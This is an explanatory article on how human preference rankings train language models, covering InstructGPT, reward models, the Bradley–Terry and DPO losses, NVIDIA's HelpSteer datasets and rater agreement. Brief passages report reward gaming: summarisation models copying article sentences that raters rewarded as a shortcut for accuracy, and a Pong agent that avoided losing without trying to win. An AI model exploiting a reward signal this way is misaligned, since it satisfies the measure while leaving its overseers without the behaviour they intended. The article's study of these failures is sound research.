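# Human preference rankings of model outputs as training data: cost, labour and what they add over automatic selection

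## What a preference ranking is and where it enters training

A preference ranking is one person's ordering, from best to worst, of several responses from a language model to the same prompt (the text a user types in). Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people, called raters, to make these rankings, then use the rankings to train later versions of the model. Raters may be employees, contractors or crowd workers. Their rankings are slow and costly to collect, so developers have also built automatic rules that pick or order responses without anyone reading them.

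*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes screenshots of the tool that raters used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that came just before ChatGPT. In the example shown, the prompt asks for a summary of a news article about research on parrots. The rater first reads the summaries one at a time, scores each from 1 to 7, and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. Then all five summaries appear together, and the rater sorts them into columns from rank 1, the best, to rank 5, the worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses that seemed about equally good. The summaries differ over what the research showed. In one, parrots imitate human speech with ease. In another, they understand numbers up to six, and in a third, green-winged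 parrots can tell apart two noises that differ only in order. To rank the summaries accurately, the rater has to go back to the article.

A ranking without ties of five responses to the same prompt implies ten preference comparisons, each a judgment of which of two responses is better. In general, ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives six to thirty-six comparisons.

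What counts as "better" is partly the company's decision. When collecting training data, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, it reversed that priority for most tasks and told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The same person could rank the same five responses differently under the two sets of instructions.

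### How one model gives several responses

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this definition. For a text made of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$, it comes to

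$$P(\text{text}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \cdots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1}).$$

The computer produces a response by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Suppose that after "Parrots can" the model gives 60% to "imitate" and 40% to "count". Two runs may draw different words here, and because every later probability depends on the words already in the text, they can produce quite different summaries.

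A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60–40 split sharpens to about 69–31. At zero, the computer always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same text and a rater would have nothing to compare. The responses don't all have to come from one model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed raters summaries from the model in training, its starting version, various baselines and the people who had written the original posts.

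### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting it until it predicts the next token well across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped.

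The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example responses. For InstructGPT, raters wrote the examples, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers.

Rankings enter after that. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts human preference. The assistant then produces fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. (A later method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

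RLHF already automates part of the rater's job, because a reward model scores the responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's raters ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts. The reinforcement learning then used another set of 31,144 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored about 256,000 responses in each training run.

Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation, changes the model token by token toward one given text, while preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Stiennon and colleagues criticised imitation for treating all departures from the example alike, so that inventing a fact may count for no more than choosing a different synonym. Imitation also pushes the model to copy the bad examples in the training set along with the good ones.

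### Why people compare instead of writing

One reason to have raters compare responses instead of writing them is that people can often recognize good work that they could not produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, aimed their method at tasks of this kind, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. Few people could control the robot's joints by hand, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Lambert applies the same reasoning to text in *Preference Data*, arguing that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

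The other reason is that nobody can write a formula for a good answer, though people have tried for narrow tasks. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but critics have long pointed out that it tracks human judgments of quality poorly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries separately for ROUGE and for their reward model, raters preferred those optimised for the reward model.

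Raters can compare responses or give each one a mark out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and Christiano and colleagues found the same with video clips. Showing several responses at once also saves labour, because the rater reads the prompt only once.

A comparison records only that one response was ranked above another. All the responses may be wrong, in which case the top-ranked one is only the least bad. Judging is also easier than writing only if the rater checks the responses, which people under time pressure may not do.

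### From Atari games to chatbots, 2017–2022

Researchers had trained software on people's ratings before 2017, mostly for simple tasks. Four projects then extended the method from games to general assistants, each using more human data than the last.

| Year | Work | What raters judged | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game, 900 for the backflip |
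| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Four continuations or summaries, of which the rater picked the best | 5,000 choices per style task, 60,000 for summaries |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine responses to a general prompt, in order | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |

The figures in the last column use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Ouyang and colleagues counted prompts. With six to thirty-six comparisons per prompt, their rankings come to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

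The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues included an early test of human judgment against a rule. Games and robot simulators have a true score, so the researchers could replace the rater with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip. On most tasks the human answers were as useful as the program's or somewhat less so; in the robot tasks they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. Human comparisons did better on two tasks. The advantage was clear with a walking robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, the software rarely passed another car by chance and so had little score to learn from, but raters gave credit for any progress toward passing one. Each human result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the raters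 seem to have supplied information that the official score lacked.

The same project showed that the timing of comparisons matters. In a test with simulated raters, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on without end. As the software's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered. Developers of language models have the same worry, so they prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model being trained or a close relative of it.

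Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using OpenAI's GPT-2. To get story continuations with a positive mood, they trained one model on 5,000 human choices and another on the scores of an automatic classifier that had learned to spot positive product reviews. Raters preferred the first model's text 77% of the time. In summarisation, the models learned what raters rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted. They mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since a copied sentence is unlikely to misstate the article. But raters did not prefer these models' summaries to those of a trivial program that copied the article's first three sentences.

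Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, dealt with this largely by managing the raters more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Raters then preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the best model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

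InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask, using a team of about 40 contractors. Raters preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Much of that gap is unrelated to the rankings, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. A carefully written prompt improved GPT-3's responses and supervised fine-tuning improved them more, but training on the rankings brought a further gain. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 contractors.

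### Current practice

When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it said that it had used InstructGPT's methods with slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from the single pipeline of 2022 to the recipes of 2026, in which developers train many specialist models and combine them. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning with reasoning problems, mostly ones whose answers a program can check. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek still used reward models for general preferences, alongside correctness checks for reasoning problems.

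Developers now also have language models make the comparisons. Lambert calls this AI feedback a default method but says it has clearly not replaced human data completely. Many in the industry regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors, which may be why so little is public. Developers do not publish the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the leading models, and according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent collections that developers have released for their models are the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the value of human rankings from published experiments, many on smaller or older models.

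Those experiments compare human rankings with several kinds of rules, each of which does part of what the rater with the five parrot summaries does. A program can count words, a reward model can predict which summary most raters would like, and another language model can compare each summary with the article. Which part of a rater's judgment can a rule reproduce, and what is lost when a rule replaces the rater?

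## How a ranking becomes a training signal

Before a model can learn from a rater's judgment, developers have to turn that judgment into numbers, and each step drops part of it. The steps are easiest to follow at NVIDIA, which has published its instructions to raters along with its data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reproduces an example from those instructions. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response A gives the winner as Spain, on 13 July in Munich, and response B gives it as England, on 14 July in Berlin. Spain did win, but on 14 July in Berlin, so A contains two mistakes and B only one. Raters should still put A first, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

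### The screen and the instructions

NVIDIA's raters see a prompt, any earlier conversation, and two responses. They first score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Then they choose the better one, rate how much better it is, and explain the choice in 10 to 50 words. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. Overall helpfulness counts most in the choice, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity normally matter only when the two responses are tied on everything else. Raters skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a model can't learn people's preferences on those subjects from this dataset.

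Other companies show raters different screens. Anthropic's early raters held a conversation with the model and picked the better of two replies. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two replies side by side, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, adds a button for ties. The simplest screen has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which rate one response without comparing it to another. Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, because researchers have barely studied how small changes affect people's choices. Response speed may also matter, since users can mistake a reasoning model for a less intelligent one if it replies too fast.

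### Ratings, grades and ties

Comparing two responses directly reveals some preferences that subtracting one 1–5 rating from the other would miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters supply both ratings and comparisons. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90, but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Training reward models on comparisons derived from the ratings also gave disappointing results. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the ratings as background information.

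Raters for both HelpSteer datasets compare responses on a six-point scale, marking one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They can also mark both responses as invalid, but they can't declare a tie. NVIDIA left that option out to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Anthropic's early eight-point scale also had no midpoint, but OpenAI encouraged ties for InstructGPT.

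Even when raters cannot mark a tie, averaging their judgments can produce one. Three to five people judged each HelpSteer pair, and NVIDIA averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs rounded to zero, and NVIDIA left them out of training. HelpSteer3-Preference raters who thought two responses were equal had instructions to slightly prefer the shorter one, so their labels look the same as those of raters who actually preferred brevity.

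### Conversations of several turns

In a longer conversation, developers can ask raters to judge every reply or only the last. If raters judge every reply, the conversation usually continues from the reply they chose, and a single chat yields several comparisons. These comparisons overlap, and Lambert warns that splitting a chat into separate training prompts can bias the data. He also raises a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the reply. Prompt writers may favour replies that flatter their own views, but a separate judge would have to step in before each new turn, which makes live conversation impractical.

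NVIDIA asked annotators to judge only the last reply in each conversation. The conversations came from real users of ChatGPT, but NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from other models, so a user's follow-up could refer to something missing from the new reply. NVIDIA's researchers checked about a hundred of these conversations before the work began and found such mismatches rare.

### The public datasets

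Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and the volunteer project Open Assistant (2023) were the first general collections of human comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA judge both low in quality by later standards, because the responses came from weak models or the raters had little supervision. The HelpSteer datasets follow stricter standards.

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
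| Pairs | 9,125, of which 7,118 were usable for training | 40,476, including ties |
| Raters per pair | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Scale | Six steps, no tie | Six steps, no tie |
| Content | General prompts in English | 18,638 general, 8,857 code, 8,063 in 13 other languages, 4,918 science and mathematics |
| Average length of prompt and earlier conversation | 711 characters | 2,638 characters |

More than 6,400 people worked on the later set. NVIDIA required raters to have a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience for code prompts and fluency for prompts in other languages. For both sets, it discarded pairs on which even the three closest ratings were far apart. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three ratings would span four points, so NVIDIA would drop the pair. Dropping such pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes questions on which people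 differ.

### From an ordering to pairs

When a rater chooses between two responses, the choice is already a single comparison. Software has to split a longer ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's raters sometimes ranked nine responses, which gives 36 pairs.

Those 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 independent judgments could. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Without ties, nine responses can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a ranking gives at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Thirty-six independent comparisons could give 36 bits. If the rater misreads one of the nine responses, the error can also affect all eight pairs that contain it.

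When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model, they first shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate item. The model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones badly. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appeared in eight separate updates. The team then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged over them. Accuracy on new comparisons rose considerably, and training took less compute because the model had to score each response only once.

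### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a score, or reward, $r$, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

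The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives the Spain response 1.2 and the England response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the Spain response is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69.

Training then compares the prediction with the rater's actual choice. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

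$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater chose Spain and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater chose England. An update widens the gap between the two rewards in the first case and narrows it in the second. The size of the gradient with respect to that gap equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater rejected (0.31 and 0.69 respectively), so the model changes most when it failed to predict the rater's choice.

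The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Only differences between rewards affect the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the rater's choice as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward on its own doesn't show whether a response is good. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' own written examples averaged zero.

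The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that every response can be placed on a single scale. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out that people's preferences depend on context, change over time and can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce. The model may not be the best way to use even ordinary comparisons. In experiments that used an existing reward model as ground truth, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that plain classifiers generally did better. It also found that comparing responses to different prompts trained better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, as raters normally do.

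The loss above also doesn't include how strongly the rater preferred one response. NVIDIA tried two ways of including this, with a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. The first subtracts $m$ from the difference in rewards, so the model has to separate the responses by more than $m$ before the loss becomes small. The second multiplies the whole loss by $m$, which is like showing the model the same pair $m$ times. If a rater marks Spain as "better" ($m = 2$), the loss rises from 0.37 to 1.46 with the first method and to 0.74 with the second.

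Wang and colleagues tested the losses on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. The ordinary loss and subtraction both reached 91.5%, and multiplication reached 92.7%. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and one trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons with the multiplied loss reached 93.7%. The gaps are small, but they suggest that ratings and comparisons each contain information the other lacks.

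### Imitating the winners

Developers can use the finished comparisons in three ways. The simplest is to keep the top-ranked responses and fine-tune the model to imitate them. In the football example, the model would learn that Spain won, but also the wrong date and city. This method discards the losing responses, so the training data no longer shows which parts of the winning response made it better.

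The loss may be smaller than it sounds. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, and the trained models barely changed. Improving the chosen responses helped consistently. The rejected responses still seem to contribute something, because *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found that DPO on pairs written by another model beat fine-tuning on that model's text.

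### Training a reward model

Training a reward model uses both the preferred and the rejected output in each comparison but discards the rater's reasons. If the developer averages several raters' choices, the record of who chose what is also lost. The reasons are not easy to use. NVIDIA trained one model to write out the raters' justifications before giving a verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a version that gave only the verdict.

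What the developer gets in exchange is a scorer for responses that no rater has seen, which reinforcement learning needs.

### Training directly with DPO

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, set out how DPO does without a reward model, a derivation that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from the aim of RLHF, high rewards with little drift from a reference model, which is usually the fine-tuned model. A number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For any reward $r$, this problem has an exact solution. The ideal model $\pi^*$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

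$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run backwards, to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

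$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

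The reward is now calculated from the assistant's own probabilities. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance is 0.5 for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching the 0.8 gap of the football example means raising the probability of the Spain response, relative to the England one, by a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. Over 200 tokens, an average rise of only about 4% per token is enough.

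DPO saves memory and a stage of training, but it ties the model to the pairs in the dataset. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one becomes less likely faster. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response could never appear in the comparisons. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so training does shift the probabilities of missing responses, but no comparison guides the change. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, concludes that DPO can generalise poorly when the data cover few of the possible answers, whereas an explicit reward model can score new ones.

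Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily produce a better model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses in which DPO leaves the model worse than it started, even with unlimited comparisons. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have improved it. DPO's result in this case depends on how often raters compared each pair, even though that frequency is unrelated to which response is best. A single constructed case doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

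### Why comparisons go stale

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data strictly means data from the latest version of a model. People can't rank new responses after every update, so developers of language models use responses from closely related versions instead. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, were between responses from its fine-tuned versions, with some from versions that had been through reinforcement learning.

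Once training has changed the model, old comparisons cover mistakes that it no longer makes and leave out its new ones. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes how DPO can stall when the model would hardly ever write either response in a pair. In *CroCo*, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from DPO on another model's responses, but it improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own.

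A reward model can also train an assistant badly if the two are mismatched, even when it scores well on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same assistant, a fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they suited the assistant. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model or trained on a different set of prompts, and this happened even with some of the top scorers. The mismatch caused no such drop when the reward models only had to pick the best of 16 finished responses. Lambert cites this work as evidence for on-policy data, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the reward model's starting model or its whole training set, not just which model had written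 the responses.

Whether a model learns more from its own responses or from other models' responses can depend on how capable it already is. Sun and colleagues trained several models with DPO, using either fresh responses from the model itself or a fixed public set from other models, both labelled by a reward model. Meta's Llama 3, already a capable assistant, gained 9.5 points on an automatic test from its own responses and 3.1 from the fixed set. Zephyr, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the fixed set. After that first round, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses, improving by 12.5 points compared with 3.0 from more of the fixed set. A weak model probably writes too few good responses for any ranking of them to help much.

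This suggests moving the model toward the data first to get more out of old or borrowed comparisons. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tried this on a model that handles images and text, using pairs that other researchers had gathered for a different model series. Plain DPO learned slowly. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO made training steadier.

None of these experiments tests whether a human dataset becomes less useful as newer models are developed. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, but developers collect it anyway. In a typical contract, he writes, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Meta went through 14 such batches for Llama 2. If training falls behind schedule, a buyer ends up paying for rankings of responses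 from models it no longer trusts.

Public datasets can't be renewed in this way. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and a much stronger model would write few of those responses today. Raters also checked answers against the facts as of the end of July 2024, so a response they marked as correct may now be wrong.

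## Disagreement, error and bias in human rankings

In most published datasets, two people who judge the same pair of responses choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. Raters can also agree because they share a bias.

### How often raters agree

An agreement rate depends on who is judging, how hard the pairs are and which cases the developer leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. They trained their raters, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and asked them to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did much less of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement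 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They chose crowd workers for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their workers agreed with the researchers less often, though the team suspected that its sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually hard.

Spending more time on each comparison does not necessarily increase agreement. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experts compared finished work from their own occupations. They took over an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time.

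| Work | What people judged | Who was compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | Raters with each other | 72% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to general prompts | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| | | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Pairs of chat replies | Crowd workers with researchers | About 63% |
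| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts with each other | 71% |

Agreement was lower in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. However, the raters were picking the best of four texts, so chance agreement was only 25%.

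Newer datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For a choice between two responses, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after filtering the data so that no pair had labels more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. This figure looks far better than anything in the table, but a rough calculation from the published spread of the labels suggests that the two-point limit alone guarantees a kappa of about 0.65.

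In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between raters with the discarded labels included. They found a weighted kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2, whereas NVIDIA had published 0.88 for the filtered comparisons. Filtering probably explains much of the gap, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Zhang's team derived preferences from the raters' separate helpfulness scores. For MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, the unfiltered figure was 0.27.

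Agreement also varies with the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 for a trait called "Endorse", with an error range of 0.04 to 0.64. Agreement between ordinary people's average ratings and the experts' ratings was lower on soothing (0.53) and about the same on "Endorse" (0.41). Crowd workers can disagree a great deal even with careful checks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them rated 900 assistant responses, and each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on a similar scale.

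### What one comparison is worth

A simple model turns an agreement rate into an amount of information. Assume that every pair has one correct answer, and that each rater finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

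If raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A perfectly reliable comparison between two equally likely answers would carry one bit. A comparison that is right with probability $p$ carries

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits},$$

or about 0.36 bits at 84%. It therefore takes nearly three such comparisons to carry as much information as one without errors. The value is sensitive to the agreement rate: 63% agreement would mean about 0.20 bits per comparison, and 80% about 0.49.

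If three raters judge each pair and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%. The majority vote then carries 0.64 bits of information about which output is better. If the same three people judged three different pairs, their choices would together carry about 1.09 bits. This helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair.

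Their data can also be used to check the model. Individual raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time on pairs that several people had judged. If errors are independent and everyone is equally accurate, a majority of three should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%. If raters had instead agreed on the easy pairs and guessed on all the others, the figure would have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

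At least for summaries, people can resolve most disagreements by talking. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Some may have given way to a colleague without being convinced, but the researchers could settle many of the disputes by checking the original post.

Comparisons may become less informative as models improve. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons, each with better responses than the last, and it predicted the raters' choices 74%, 70% and 67% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared an early model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained on preferences.

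### How training averages out random errors

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it can tolerate many wrong ones. Suppose 70% of careful raters would choose a detailed answer over a vague one, but raters accidentally reverse 16% of all choices. The detailed answer still wins about 64% of the time. Its lead is smaller, but with enough comparisons the reward model can still learn the right order. Random error, whether from misreading, tiredness or clicking without looking, mainly means that developers need more data.

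Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowd workers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. This is probably because the model had averaged out individual workers' mistakes.

Removing doubtful labels can make a reward model worse. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each choice. Low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than the others, but leaving them out made it less accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests this is because the pairs with the highest agreement may differ only in superficial ways, so a model has little to learn from them.

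### Errors and differences of taste

The model above assumes that each pair has a correct answer. But the agreement rate would also be 73% if, in every pair, 84% of people sincerely preferred one response and 16% the other. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, someone has to read the disputed pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured rater disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Three of the researchers then worked out the causes of disagreement in a sample of 50 pairs from each dataset.

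| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes of disagreement. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words and the other 53, so people might well differ on which is better. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's qualities and the other imitated its command line, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

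An error in a response doesn't prove that a rater was careless, because people may notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters. Differences of taste and interpretation seem to account for most of the disagreement in these two datasets, though the samples are small and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

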